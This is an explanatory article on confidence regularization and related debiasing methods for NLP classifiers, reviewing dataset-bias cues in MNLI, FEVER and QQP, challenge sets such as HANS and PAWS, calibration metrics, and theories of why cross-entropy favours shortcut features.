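# Confidence regularization against dataset bias, and why in-domain accuracy can fall when out-of-domain robustness rises

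## Dataset bias, overconfidence and two kinds of test

Confidence regularization is a method for training classifiers, programs that assign each input one label from a fixed set. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) proposed it in *Mind the Trade-off* as a remedy for dataset bias, which is a link between a superficial feature and the label that holds in the training data but not in the task at large. A classifier that relies on such a link does well on test data collected in the same way as the training data, but fails where the link is missing. Earlier remedies made classifiers more robust but often lowered their accuracy on the original test data. Confidence regularization is meant to avoid this drop by training the classifier to assign lower probabilities to its predictions on examples that can be solved from the superficial feature alone. Researchers have explained the drop in three ways,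 which lead to different expectations about whether any method can prevent it.

### Probabilities and cross-entropy

The classifiers in this literature read two sentences and label the relation between them. Most build on BERT, a language model that Google trained on a large body of text. Researchers fine-tune it by training it further on the labelled pairs of one task. For each pair, the network computes one score per label, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. If the probabilities for three labels are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the classifier predicts the first label with a confidence of 0.7.

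Training changes the network's parameters so as to lower the cross-entropy loss. For a single example with correct label y, the loss is

loss = −log p(y)

where p(y) is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.5 costs 0.69, a probability of 0.9 costs 0.11 and a probability of 0.99 costs 0.01. The loss therefore keeps falling long after the prediction is right, and training keeps pushing the probability towards 1. The loss also takes no account of where the probability came from. A superficial feature that goes with the label lowers it as effectively as the evidence the task is about, and is often quicker to learn.

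### Three tasks with give-away features

*Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (He, Zha and Wang, 2019) gives the example of a classifier that takes "I love dogs" to contradict "I don't love cats". Negation words often accompany contradictions in its training data, so the classifier has learned to rely on them instead of on meaning. The negation word is the bias cue. The core cue, the evidence the task is about, is the meaning of the two sentences taken together. *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases* (Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych, 2020) defines a biased example as one that a model can solve from the bias cue alone.

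The dogs and cats example comes from natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. A common training set is MNLI, with 392,000 pairs. Crowd workers wrote three hypotheses for each premise, one that had to be true, one that might be true and one that could not be true. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, found that this procedure left clues to the label in the hypotheses. For example, workers often wrote a contradiction by adding a word such as "no", "never" or "nothing". A simple text classifier given only the hypothesis labelled 53.9% of one MNLI test set correctly, against 35.4% for always guessing the most common label, even though entailment cannot be judged without the premise.

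Word overlap is the other well-known bias cue in MNLI. When all the words of the hypothesis also occur in the premise, the label is usually entailment. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) reports 2,158 training pairs that fit this rule and 261 that break it. Even the exceptions do little to correct a classifier that relies on the rule. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, so the classifier can keep the overlap rule and add a second superficial one about negation.

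In fact verification, a classifier is given a claim and a passage of evidence, and predicts whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or does not settle it. In the FEVER dataset, the label can often be predicted from the claim alone. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained a BERT classifier on claims without any evidence and reached 61.7% accuracy, where guessing yields a third. Annotators had made false claims by altering true ones, often with a negative phrase. In the training data, 83% of claims containing "did not" are labelled "refutes", as are 88% of those containing "failed to". World knowledge that BERT gained from its training text, which includes Wikipedia, probably accounts for little of the accuracy. When Schuster and colleagues replaced the pre-trained word vectors in another claim-only classifier with random ones,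 its accuracy fell only from 57.3% to 54.1%.

In paraphrase identification, the third task, the classifier decides whether two questions have the same meaning. Quora Question Pairs (QQP) contains about 400,000 pairs from Quora, labelled as duplicate or non-duplicate. The non-duplicates are mostly related questions in different words. Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019), in *PAWS*, found only about 1,000 pairs with exactly the same words, and just 20% of those were not paraphrases. High word overlap therefore predicts the label well in QQP, though not in English generally.

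### In-domain tests and challenge sets

Ordinary test data cannot expose this kind of reliance, because they are drawn like the training data and contain the same link between bias cue and label. A classifier that uses the link therefore still scores well. Such data are called in-domain or, in many papers, "in-distribution". MNLI has two in-domain test sets, a "matched" one from the genres of the training data and a "mismatched" one from other genres. Gururangan and colleagues describe the mismatched set as out-of-domain, whereas Utama and colleagues count it as in-distribution. For dataset bias, "in-distribution" is the better description, because the give-away words remain when the genre changes. The hypothesis-only classifier did almost as well on the mismatched set (52.3%) as on the matched one.

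Out-of-domain data here means test data in which the link between feature and label differs from the one in the training data. A challenge set is an out-of-domain test set built so that a model relying on one particular bias gives wrong answers.

McCoy and colleagues built the challenge set HANS to test whether models rely on the overlap bias in MNLI. For the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge", a rule that predicts entailment from word overlap is right when the premise is "The judge was paid by the actor" but wrong when it is "The actor was paid by the judge". HANS contains 30,000 pairs generated from templates, half of them entailed and half not, in three groups. In the first group, the hypothesis reuses words from the premise. In the second, it is an unbroken stretch of the premise ("The doctor near the actor danced" and "The actor danced"). In the third, it is a complete grammatical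 unit of the premise ("If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The artist slept"). In 2019, BERT and three older networks, all trained on MNLI, labeled nearly every HANS pair as entailment. Their accuracy on the non-entailed half was mostly below 10%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

MNLI-hard tests whether a model relies on give-away words in the hypothesis. Gururangan and colleagues built it by keeping only the MNLI test pairs that their hypothesis-only classifier got wrong. The best of the three NLI networks they tried scored 77.0% on the full matched set and 64.1% on its hard portion. They warn that such filtering can create a new bias, because once the contradictions containing "no" are removed, the word becomes a sign that the label is something else.

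Schuster and colleagues did more of the work by hand to build FEVER-Symmetric. For each of 239 original claim-evidence pairs, they wrote a new claim and new evidence that have the same relation to each other but state a contrary fact. For example, one original pair has the claim that Tim Roth is an English actor and evidence that supports it, so the new pair has the claim that he is American and evidence that supports that. Swapping the evidence between these pairs gives two more pairs, both refuted. Every claim then appears once as supported and once as refuted, so a classifier that ignores the evidence can only guess. The set has only 956 pairs, so a difference of about a point between two classifiers is weak evidence that one is better.

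PAWS is the equivalent test for QQP. Zhang and colleagues swapped words within real sentences, turning "Flights from New York to Florida" into "Flights from Florida to New York", and used a language model to discard unnatural results. Five people then judged whether each pair was a paraphrase. Of the pairs drawn from Quora, 31.3% are paraphrases. A BERT classifier trained on QQP scored over 90% on QQP but 33% on these pairs. Adding about 12,000 PAWS pairs to its training data raised its score on the PAWS pairs to 85% and left its QQP score unchanged. The network could therefore learn to use word order, but QQP contained too few examples that required it. The result also means that robustness can rise without lowering in-domain accuracy when the missing examples are added. Writing and checking such examples is expensive, however, so much of the research has looked for ways to train on the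 existing biased data.

### Confidence and calibration

Confidence regularization approaches the problem through the probabilities themselves, so it needs a standard for when a probability is too high. A classifier is calibrated when its confidence agrees with the share of its predictions that are right: out of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write the condition as

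P(prediction is correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a classifier departs from this. One sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × |accₘ − confₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of predictions in bin m, n is the total number of predictions, accₘ is the share of predictions in the bin that are correct, and confₘ is the average confidence in the bin.

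For example, a classifier with three labels might make ten predictions, with four in a bin for confidences up to 0.5 and six in a bin for higher confidences. The confidences in the lower bin are 0.40, 0.40, 0.50 and 0.50, which average 0.45. Two predictions are right, so accuracy is 0.50 and the gap is 0.05. The confidences in the upper bin are 0.80, 0.90, 0.90, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.95, which average 0.90. Four predictions are right, so accuracy is 0.67 and the gap is 0.23. The ECE is 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.23, or about 0.16, often written as 16% in papers. The classifier is slightly underconfident in the lower bin and clearly overconfident in the upper one, but ECE does not distinguish the two because it adds up absolute gaps.

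Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) point out in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that calibration, by definition, also depends on the data used to measure it. In MNLI, 2,158 of the 2,419 overlapping pairs (89%) fit the rule. A classifier that answered "entailment" to every such pair with a confidence of 0.89 would be perfectly calibrated on them. On HANS, where half the pairs are entailments, the same classifier would be right half the time at the same confidence, a gap of 0.39. A model can therefore have a low in-domain ECE while relying entirely on the bias cue.

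Guo and colleagues reported in 2017 that neural networks had become more accurate but also overconfident. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, a five-layer network of an older design had an ECE of 4.85%, while a 110-layer network had one of 16.53%. Calibration was worse with greater depth and width, batch normalization (a technique that steadies training) and weaker weight decay (a penalty on large parameters), though Guo and colleagues did not claim to have established the cause. In their explanation, once a network labels almost all its training examples correctly, training can lower the loss further only by raising the network's confidence. They also found that a simple fix, temperature scaling, reduced the 110-layer network's ECE to 1.26%. It divides all the scores by one constant before the softmax, and a constant above 1 flattens the probabilities without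 changing the predicted label.

Neural networks can no longer be assumed to be overconfident. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found recent image classifiers underconfident on in-domain images; ConvNeXt, for example, had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 9.4%. In large language models, calibration depends heavily on the stage of training. Nakkiran and colleagues found that models trained only to predict text were well calibrated on question answering, but that instruction-tuning by reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning each broke the calibration. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) likewise notes that instruction tuning and training on human feedback hurt calibration even where they improve accuracy. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found errors in both directions, with stated confidence too high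 on logical reasoning and too low on sets of questions that the models found easy.

Research on dataset bias mostly concerns an older, smaller model, BERT fine-tuned with cross-entropy. According to the survey of earlier work in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Model-Based Entity Matching* (2025), BERT and RoBERTa are less miscalibrated than the networks of 2017, but still not well calibrated. Utama and colleagues measured an ECE of 9.0% for ordinary BERT on in-domain MNLI data, but ECE alone does not show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident.

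### Bias-only models and the earlier methods

Methods that came before confidence regularization start by identifying the biased examples. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, do this with a bias-only model, a weak classifier trained only on the bias cue. For the give-away words in MNLI, the model reads only the hypothesis, and for FEVER only the claim. For word overlap, it receives a few hand-made features, such as the share of hypothesis words that also occur in the premise. For each example, the model outputs a set of probabilities b, one per label, and the probability of the correct label is the bias weight, β. A β near 1 means that the correct label can be predicted from the bias cue alone, while a β near 0 means that the cue favors a wrong label. Researchers must already know what the bias is to choose the model's inputs.

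Suppose a training example pairs the premise "The judge whom the actor paid" with the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge", and the correct label is entailment. The bias-only model, which detects the word overlap, assigns a probability of 0.9 to entailment and 0.05 to each of the other two labels, so β is 0.9. The main model, still early in training, assigns 0.4 to entailment and 0.3 to each of the others.

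Example reweighting multiplies the loss of each example by one minus its bias weight:

loss = −(1 − β) log p(y)

The biased pair now counts for a tenth of its normal loss, while a pair with a β of 0.1 counts for nine tenths. Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, sharpen the effect by squaring the factor, which leaves the biased pair with a hundredth. The approach needs at least some examples that the bias-only model gets wrong. Clark and colleagues demonstrated this by adding to MNLI an artificial token that usually ruled out one of the three labels without singling out the right one. The bias-only model then gave the correct label about 50% on almost every example, the weights came out nearly equal, and reweighting did little. (The reweighting that Schuster and colleagues used on FEVER is a different procedure. It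 raises the weight of claims that contain a give-away phrase but carry another label, until the phrase no longer predicts anything.)

Product of experts multiplies the two models' probabilities label by label, rescales the products so that they add up to one, and computes the loss on the result:

p̂ = softmax(log p + log b), loss = −log p̂(y)

This loss updates only the main model. The bias-only model stays fixed and is not used at test time. For the biased pair, the products are 0.36, 0.015 and 0.015, which rescale to 0.92, 0.04 and 0.04. The size of the loss gradient on the main model's score for the correct label is one minus that label's combined probability, so it falls from 0.6 in ordinary training to 0.08. If the correct label were neutral and both models gave the same outputs, the gradient would grow from 0.7 to 0.96. The main model therefore learns very little from a biased example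 and more than usual from one where the bias cue is misleading. If the bias-only model gives every label the same probability, the gradient is the same as in ordinary training.

Clark and colleagues justify the multiplication with Bayes' rule. If the bias cue and the rest of the input are independent once the label is fixed, then

P(label | input) ∝ P(label | rest of input) × P(label | bias cue) / P(label)

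The bias-only model supplies the factor for the bias cue, and the main model fits the data best by supplying the factor for the rest. Xiong, Chen and colleagues start from the same decomposition in *Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods* (2021). In it, the main model learns the right factor if the bias-only model's probabilities are accurate. In 2019, He and colleagues developed a closely related method that trains a second model on what a biased model fails to predict.

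The independence assumption can fail. In another artificial test, Clark and colleagues put a token before the hypothesis that usually matched the label, and a marker after it that showed when the token was random. Only the main model received the marker. When the token was random, the main model assigned an average probability of 22.5% to the label the token indicated, whereas an unbiased model would assign 33%. The main model had learned to offset the bias-only model's contribution, and it kept doing so after the bias-only model was removed.

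Learned-mixin is their answer to this:

p̂ = softmax(log p + g(x) log b)

The factor g(x), a small learned function of the input that is never negative, sets how much the bias-only model counts. A biased example is treated as it would be under product of experts when g(x) is 1, and gets the ordinary loss when g(x) is 0. Using g(x) brought the average probability in the test with the marker to 34.5%, close to the unbiased value. However, the main model can learn the bias itself and set g(x) to 0 everywhere, so Clark and colleagues added a penalty against that. Lacking suitable development data, they chose the penalty's strength on the test set, which makes the scores of that variant look somewhat better than they should.

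### Higher on one test, lower on the other

These methods worked on challenge sets. Clark and colleagues improved out-of-domain accuracy on all five of their datasets, and Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues gained 7.4 points on HANS and 9.8 on FEVER-Symmetric. But when Utama and colleagues trained BERT with product of experts and with learned-mixin on MNLI, FEVER and QQP, in-domain accuracy fell below that of ordinary BERT in most of the experiments. This drop is surprising because a biased example is not a mislabelled one. Gururangan and colleagues stress that the give-away words make no single example incorrect; the problem is how often words and labels occur together. The actor in the training pair did pay the judge, so a classifier that had learned to use the sentence structure would label the pair correctly with or without the overlap. Utama and colleagues therefore expect a debiased model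 to keep its accuracy on unambiguous examples it could already solve, if its improvement comes from better reasoning.

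## The argument that overconfidence on biased examples teaches a model the bias

Utama and colleagues wanted a model to keep learning from biased examples without learning the bias. In *Mind the Trade-off*, they argue that a model is less likely to exploit the simple cues in these examples if training keeps it from becoming overconfident on them. The training loss keeps falling as a network's response to word overlap grows, so the network soon becomes highly confident on most overlapping pairs in MNLI. This leaves little training signal for learning who did what to whom. Limiting confidence would stop the response to overlap from growing and leave room for the network to learn from other evidence.

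The argument combines three claims that need separate evidence: biased data make a model overconfident, training the model towards high confidence makes it rely on the bias cue, and lowering its confidence reduces that reliance. Overconfidence could be a reliable sign of bias without causing it, as a fever is of an infection, and lowering it might then do nothing to reduce the model's reliance on the cue.

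### The symptom: confidence in models trained on biased data

In *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, Utama and colleagues planted a bias of known strength in MNLI. They added a number to the hypothesis in 30% of the training pairs, with 0 standing for contradiction, 1 for entailment and 2 for neutral. They made four versions of the data, in which the number matched the correct label in 90%, 80%, 70% or 60% of these pairs. They fine-tuned BERT on each version and tested it on two sets of pairs that differed only in the number, which was always right in the "biased" set and always wrong in the "anti-biased" set. Early in training, accuracy reached 100% on the biased set and dropped to almost 0% on the anti-biased one. The pattern was clearest when the number was right 90% of the time, but it also appeared at 60%.

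BERT therefore picks up a superficial cue very fast, even one that is missing from most of the training data. But accuracy does not measure confidence. A model that followed the number with a probability of 0.6 would score the same on both sets as one that followed it with a probability of 0.99. Utama and colleagues looked at the probabilities of an early model and found that, after one pass over 5,000 examples, most of its predictions had a confidence of around 0.4, barely above the 0.33 of a uniform guess among three labels. Confident predictions appeared when they instead trained on 2,000 examples for three passes, long enough for the model to overfit. A model can thus rely on the bias before it becomes highly confident, which rules out the simplest causal explanation, that overconfidence has to come first. But training pushes the model towards confidence from the first step, and that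 pressure could still be what makes it rely on the bias.

Utama and colleagues also recorded the losses of individual examples during the first 15,000 steps of training on MNLI without the planted numbers. In ordinary training, the easiest quarter of each batch had losses below 0.1, which means the model gave the correct label a probability above 0.9, while most losses were still high. With example reweighting, the losses stayed closer together. Utama and colleagues take unusually low losses as a possible sign that a model is using biases. The loss curves are consistent with that interpretation but can't confirm it, because they don't show which examples had the low losses. Some pairs are easy, and a model can be highly confident in a correct answer without being overconfident.

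Medical images allow a more direct comparison because researchers can add a bias cue to one copy of a dataset and leave another clean. Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis*, did this with chest X-rays for detecting pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. The cue was either faint noise across the image or a small square in a fixed or varying position, and in training it coincided perfectly with the disease. They measured confidence at each intermediate layer by attaching a small linear classifier, called a probe, and calculating how far its output was from 0.5. On test images where the cue no longer went with the disease, the networks trained with the cue were more confident than the network trained on clean images. The noise raised confidence in the earliest layers, while the squares raised it mainly in later ones.

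Other results indicate that this confidence was unwarranted. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the chance that a classifier ranks a random diseased image above a random healthy one. On test images with the cue, the networks trained with it had an AUC of 0.49 to 0.55, close to random guessing, compared with 0.71 to 0.76 for the clean-trained network. The experiment is an extreme case, however, because the cue was never wrong in training. The training data therefore justified full confidence in the cue, which became overconfidence only when the data changed.

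The evidence is weaker for naturally occurring cues. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, applied the same kind of probes to the image encoder of MedCLIP, a model trained on medical images and text. One of their cues was the chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat a pneumothorax. Confidence stayed low through the first 13 blocks of layers. It then rose to between 0.35 and 0.41, out of a maximum of 0.5, for images with a pneumothorax, and stayed below 0.25 for images without one. Among images without a pneumothorax, confidence was higher when a drain was present. The late rise resembles what Boland and colleagues saw with the squares.

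Other results differ from those of the earlier study. Pedersen and colleagues had no clean-trained network for comparison, so the late rise may only mark the depth at which the disease itself becomes recognizable. The final probe was overconfident with and without drains, but slightly better calibrated on the images with drains, which would be surprising if drains caused the overconfidence. They found no shortcut pattern for an enlarged heart, where the suspected cue was the make of the scanner. For pneumothorax in a second dataset, the test data from one scanner contained only four positive cases, too few for a conclusion. The drain labels were also unreliable, since three of five images they inspected showed a drain despite the label "no drain".

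### The cause: how cross-entropy could favor the bias cue

The causal claim is easiest to follow with two labels, written as y = 1 and y = −1, and a single network output f(x). The margin, m = y f(x), is positive when the prediction is right and grows with confidence. The probability of the correct label and the cross-entropy loss are

p(y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m)), loss = log(1 + e^(−m))

and the size of the gradient on the output is 1 − p(y). At a margin of 0 the gradient is 0.5, at a margin of 3 it is 0.047 and at a margin of 6 it is 0.0025. It never reaches zero, so training goes on enlarging margins that are already on the right side. But it becomes so small that a confidently solved example has almost no further influence on what the network learns.

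*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) bases its explanation on the vanishing gradient. Suppose a network classifies pairs as entailment or non-entailment, and overlap alone gives the pair about the actor and the judge a margin of 6. The gradient from this pair is now a two-hundredth of its starting value, and the network has only that remainder to learn the sentence structure from. The bias cue has starved the core cue of gradient, even though both are present in the same sentence.

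Pezeshki and colleagues prove a version of this for very wide networks, whose outputs are almost linear in their parameters. They consider two features that occur partly in the same examples. Let s₁ and s₂ be the strengths of the features in the training data, with s₁ the larger, and let z₂* be the trained network's response to the weaker feature. Then

dz₂* / ds₁² < 0

Strengthening the dominant feature lowers the network's final response to the other feature, even when the other feature is unchanged. This starvation is not always harmful, and it can keep the network from fitting irrelevant details if the dominant feature is just as useful in the test data.

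Their remedy, spectral decoupling, penalizes the size of the output:

loss = log(1 + e^(−m)) + (λ/2) f(x)²

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 0.1, the loss is lowest at a margin of about 1.6, or a probability of 0.84, and rises beyond that. In the linearized network, ordinary weight decay leaves the gradients of different examples coupled through the features they share. The penalty on the output removes this coupling, so a strong feature no longer hinders the learning of a weak one.

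Pezeshki and colleagues tested the penalty, called spectral decoupling, on Colored MNIST, where a network sorts handwritten digits into 0–4 and 5–9. The color agreed with the label in 80% to 90% of the training images but in only 10% of the test images. A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, which limits a network that uses only shape to 75% accuracy. On the test images, ordinary training reached 23.7%, spectral decoupling 68.4% and training on gray images 73.0%. Spectral decoupling lowered accuracy on the training images from 91.1% to 70.0%. They used the test images to choose settings, so the result shows what the penalty can achieve, but it might do worse when the bias is unknown.

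The penalized network had still learned the color. Given blank images that contained only the misleading color, both networks predicted from it and were right just 9.4% of the time. Their predictions differed in entropy, which measures how spread out the probabilities are and is zero when one label gets all the probability. The entropy was 0.00 for the ordinary network and 0.41 for the penalized one. Because the penalized network was less confident in the color, the shape could outweigh it when both were present. This is good evidence that confidence in a bias cue matters, but it also means a model can improve on a challenge set while still relying on the cue.

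**Max-margin bias.** Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, focus instead on how margins grow. They ask why a model would use a bias cue when the core cue fully determines the label. In their artificial task, each input consists of a bias cue multiplied by ten, a core cue that always equals the label, and 298 values of random noise. The bias cue matches the label in 90% of the training examples and 10% of the test examples. A linear model trained on 1,000 examples labelled all of them correctly but was less than 40% accurate on the test data, even after 50,000 passes.

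As the margins grow, gradient descent on cross-entropy moves a linear model that can separate the training examples towards the max-margin solution, which has the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1. The bias cue is ten times as large as the core cue, so it needs only a tenth of the weight for the same effect. The model therefore uses the bias cue for the nine in ten examples where the cue is right and memorizes the exceptions through their noise. Test accuracy was about 90% on examples where the bias cue was right and about 30% where it was wrong.

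Puli and colleagues prove that the max-margin solution depends more on the bias cue than on the core cue when exceptions are rare, the noise has enough dimensions and the bias cue is large enough. They also prove that a linear model with fewer weights than training examples uses only the core cue if it gives every example the same margin, because any use of the bias cue would raise the margin where that cue is right and lower it where it is wrong.

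They therefore propose margin control, a family of losses that fall as the margin grows to a certain point and then rise. The table compares four of them with cross-entropy on three datasets. In CelebA, the task is to predict the hair color of celebrities, and the bias cue is gender. In Waterbirds, the task is to predict the type of bird, and the cue is the background. In CivilComments, the task is to predict whether an online comment is toxic, and the cue is the mention of demographic groups. Each score is the worst-group accuracy, which is the model's accuracy in percent on the combination of label and cue where it does worst. In the formulas, ℓ(m) is the cross-entropy loss log(1 + e^(−m)), σ(a) is 1 / (1 + e^(−a)), and T, u and λ are adjustable constants.

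| Loss | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy: ℓ(m) | 72.8 | 70.8 | 60.1 |
| σ-damp: ℓ(m (1 − σ(m/T))) | 79.4 | 78.6 | 69.6 |
| σ-stitch: ℓ(m) up to m = u, then ℓ(2u − m) | 81.1 | 75.9 | 67.8 |
| Marg-log: ℓ(m) + λ log(1 + f(x)²) | 82.8 | 78.2 | 68.4 |
| Spectral decoupling: ℓ(m) + λ f(x)² | 81.4 | 80.5 | 69.9 |

All four losses beat cross-entropy on all three datasets, though each score averages only two runs. Pezeshki and colleagues had earlier reported that a variant of spectral decoupling raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 40.4% to 83.2%, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%. Puli and colleagues found that the learning rate and weight decay alone could change ordinary training's worst-group accuracy by more than 20 points, and that spectral decoupling gained only 8.6 points over their well-tuned baseline.

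Limiting the size of a model's outputs does not always help. In the artificial task, a very small amount of weight decay raised test accuracy only to about 50%, and larger amounts gave lower accuracy than no weight decay. Keeping weights small favors the cue that needs the least weight, which here is the bias cue.

The success of spectral decoupling on this task is also a problem for the theory behind it. The proof of gradient starvation assumes that different training examples have little in common. In the artificial task, examples with the same label and the same bias cue are very similar, yet the penalty brings test accuracy to 100%. Puli and colleagues conclude that the penalty works by evening out the margins. Their objection limits where the proof applies, but gradient starvation can still keep a model from learning a core cue in tasks that fit the proof's assumptions better.

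**Reliance without large margins.** The margin explanation is incomplete too. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, study linear networks on data that form clusters, where the examples with the bias cue make up the largest clusters. They show that such a network learns the directions of large clusters faster and also gives them more weight at the end of training. For clusters in perpendicular directions, the final weight of cluster k under squared-error loss has the size

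wₖ = πₖ‖μₖ‖ / (v + πₖ‖μₖ‖²)

where πₖ is the cluster's share of the data, ‖μₖ‖ is the distance of its center from the origin and v is the average variance within clusters. Take two clusters at distance 1, with 90% and 10% of the data. If v is 0.1, their weights are 0.9 and 0.5. If v is zero, both weights are 1 and the imbalance disappears.

Squared error penalizes outputs that overshoot their target, so it does not reward ever larger margins, and the preference for the large cluster must have another source. Lim and colleagues also prove that, as the penalty in spectral decoupling grows without limit, the relative weights approach those of squared-error training, so a model can have tightly controlled margins and still favor the bias.

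This result is compatible with the proof that equal margins leave only the core cue, because the two concern different data. In the task of Puli and colleagues, the core cue has the same size in every example, so equal margins are possible. When examples vary within clusters, a linear model generally cannot equalize the margins, and it fits the common examples better than the rare ones. Sentence pairs surely vary in how clearly their meaning indicates a label, so the less favorable result seems the better guide for tasks like MNLI. Lim and colleagues also found shortcut learning under cross-entropy, squared error and spectral decoupling when they trained ResNet-18, a common image network, on Waterbirds and CelebA. That comparison is weaker evidence than the proof, because they defined the "shortcut labels" from the networks' predictions.

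### The remedy: penalties that treat all examples alike

Methods for lowering confidence are older than the work on dataset bias. Label smoothing, which Szegedy and colleagues introduced in 2016, moves a little of the target probability from the correct label to the others. With three labels and a smoothing of 0.1, the target becomes 0.933 for the correct label and 0.033 for each of the others. Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues (2017), in *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions*, reward entropy directly:

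loss = −log p(y) − c H(p), with H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ

The constant c sets the strength of the penalty. Both methods penalize the distance between the model's probabilities and a uniform distribution, but they measure it in opposite directions.

Pereyra and colleagues aimed to improve accuracy on ordinary test data, and the gains were modest. The entropy penalty cut the error on the CIFAR-10 image dataset from 7.04% to 6.77% when added to dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. In machine translation, it gave no improvement over dropout alone. These tests, like other in-domain tests, do not show whether a model relies on a bias.

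Uniform penalties are limited as a remedy for bias because they reduce how strongly the network responds to the bias cue without indicating which cue it should use instead. Under label smoothing, the target is 0.933 both for a pair that overlap classifies correctly and for a pair on which overlap misleads. The network can reach the target on the first pair through overlap alone, after which that pair no longer trains it to use sentence structure. On the misleading pair, where the network most needs correction, the softer target slightly weakens the correction.

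A uniform penalty can still reduce reliance on a bias, as spectral decoupling did on Colored MNIST. Boland and colleagues found the same when they pushed the predictions of every intermediate layer towards 50–50. They measured reliance as the difference between the share of diseased images detected when the cue agreed with the label and the share detected when it did not. On the chest X-rays, this gap was 0.99–1.00 after ordinary training and 0.11–0.35 with the uniform penalty, while AUC rose from 0.49–0.55 to 0.64–0.68. The cue always agreed with the label in the training data, so the network could not have learned from any example that the cue was unreliable. The improvement is what one would expect if the cue had been keeping the network from learning the real signs of disease.

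Guiding the network toward the right evidence worked even better. Boland and colleagues trained a teacher network on a fifth of the images, without the cue, and had the main network imitate its layer-by-layer predictions. This raised AUC on the chest X-rays to between 0.69 and 0.76. Using the teacher also gave a higher AUC than the uniform penalty in all three tests on skin lesion images.

Confidence penalties can also vary across inputs. According to Utama and colleagues, Feng and colleagues (2018) tried to make models easier to interpret by rewarding entropy only on inputs that look like nonsense to humans. Confidence regularization applies to every training example, but lowers confidence most on those where the bias-only model finds the correct label easily.

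## How confidence regularization works

Confidence regularization uses three models: a teacher, a main model and a bias-only model. The teacher and the main model have the same architecture, which is BERT in the experiments of Utama and colleagues. The bias-only model is a weak classifier, as in the earlier methods. The main model is trained on the teacher's probabilities instead of the labels, after a scaling step flattens those probabilities on examples where the bias-only model gives the correct label a high probability. Only the main model is used at test time.

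### From labels to soft labels

In *Mind the Trade-off*, the procedure has four steps:

1. Train the teacher on the full training set with the ordinary cross-entropy loss. For each training example, it then outputs a set of probabilities t, one per label.
2. Train the bias-only model and record the bias weight β, its probability for the correct label, for each example.
3. Raise each of the teacher's probabilities to the power 1 − β and rescale the results so that they add up to one:

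   qⱼ = tⱼ^(1 − β) / Σₖ tₖ^(1 − β)

4. Train the main model with these soft labels q in place of the correct labels:

   loss = −Σⱼ qⱼ log pⱼ

If β were 0 for every example, the procedure would just be self-distillation, which means training a network on the outputs of an identical one. The soft labels do not change during step 4, so they can be computed in one pass over the data. The main extra computation comes from fine-tuning BERT twice.

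The correct label affects the main model's training only through the teacher and β. If the teacher gets a training example wrong, the main model learns the mistake. Suppose a pair overlaps but is not an entailment, and the teacher assigns entailment a probability of 0.9. The bias-only model also predicts entailment because of the overlap, so β is close to 0 and the soft label keeps almost all of the confidence in the wrong answer. On the same pair, product of experts would push the main model harder than usual towards the correct label. A network usually fits most of its training examples, so such mistakes should be rare, but they are most likely among the exceptions to the overlap rule, and MNLI has few of those.

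### What the bias-only model sees

For the tests on HANS and PAWS, Utama and colleagues took over the word-overlap features of Clark and colleagues. They are:

- whether every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise
- whether the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise
- the share of hypothesis words that occur in the premise
- the average and the maximum distance between the word vectors of the two sentences, which let synonyms count as near matches.

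For the premise "The judge whom the actor paid" and the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge", the first three features are yes, no and 100%. All the features have the same values for the hypothesis "The judge paid the actor", which does not follow from the premise. A classifier with only these inputs cannot tell the two hypotheses apart, so any correct predictions it makes rely on overlap.

Clark and colleagues fed the features to a linear classifier and made it give neutral and contradiction equal probability, so that training would focus on separating entailment from non-entailment. They also gave entailed and non-entailed pairs the same total weight, since the classifier could otherwise have learned just that non-entailment is more common. Utama and colleagues used a simple nonlinear classifier instead. To capture words that give away the label, their hypothesis-only model for MNLI encodes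 the sentence with a small recurrent network, and their claim-only model for FEVER pools the word vectors.

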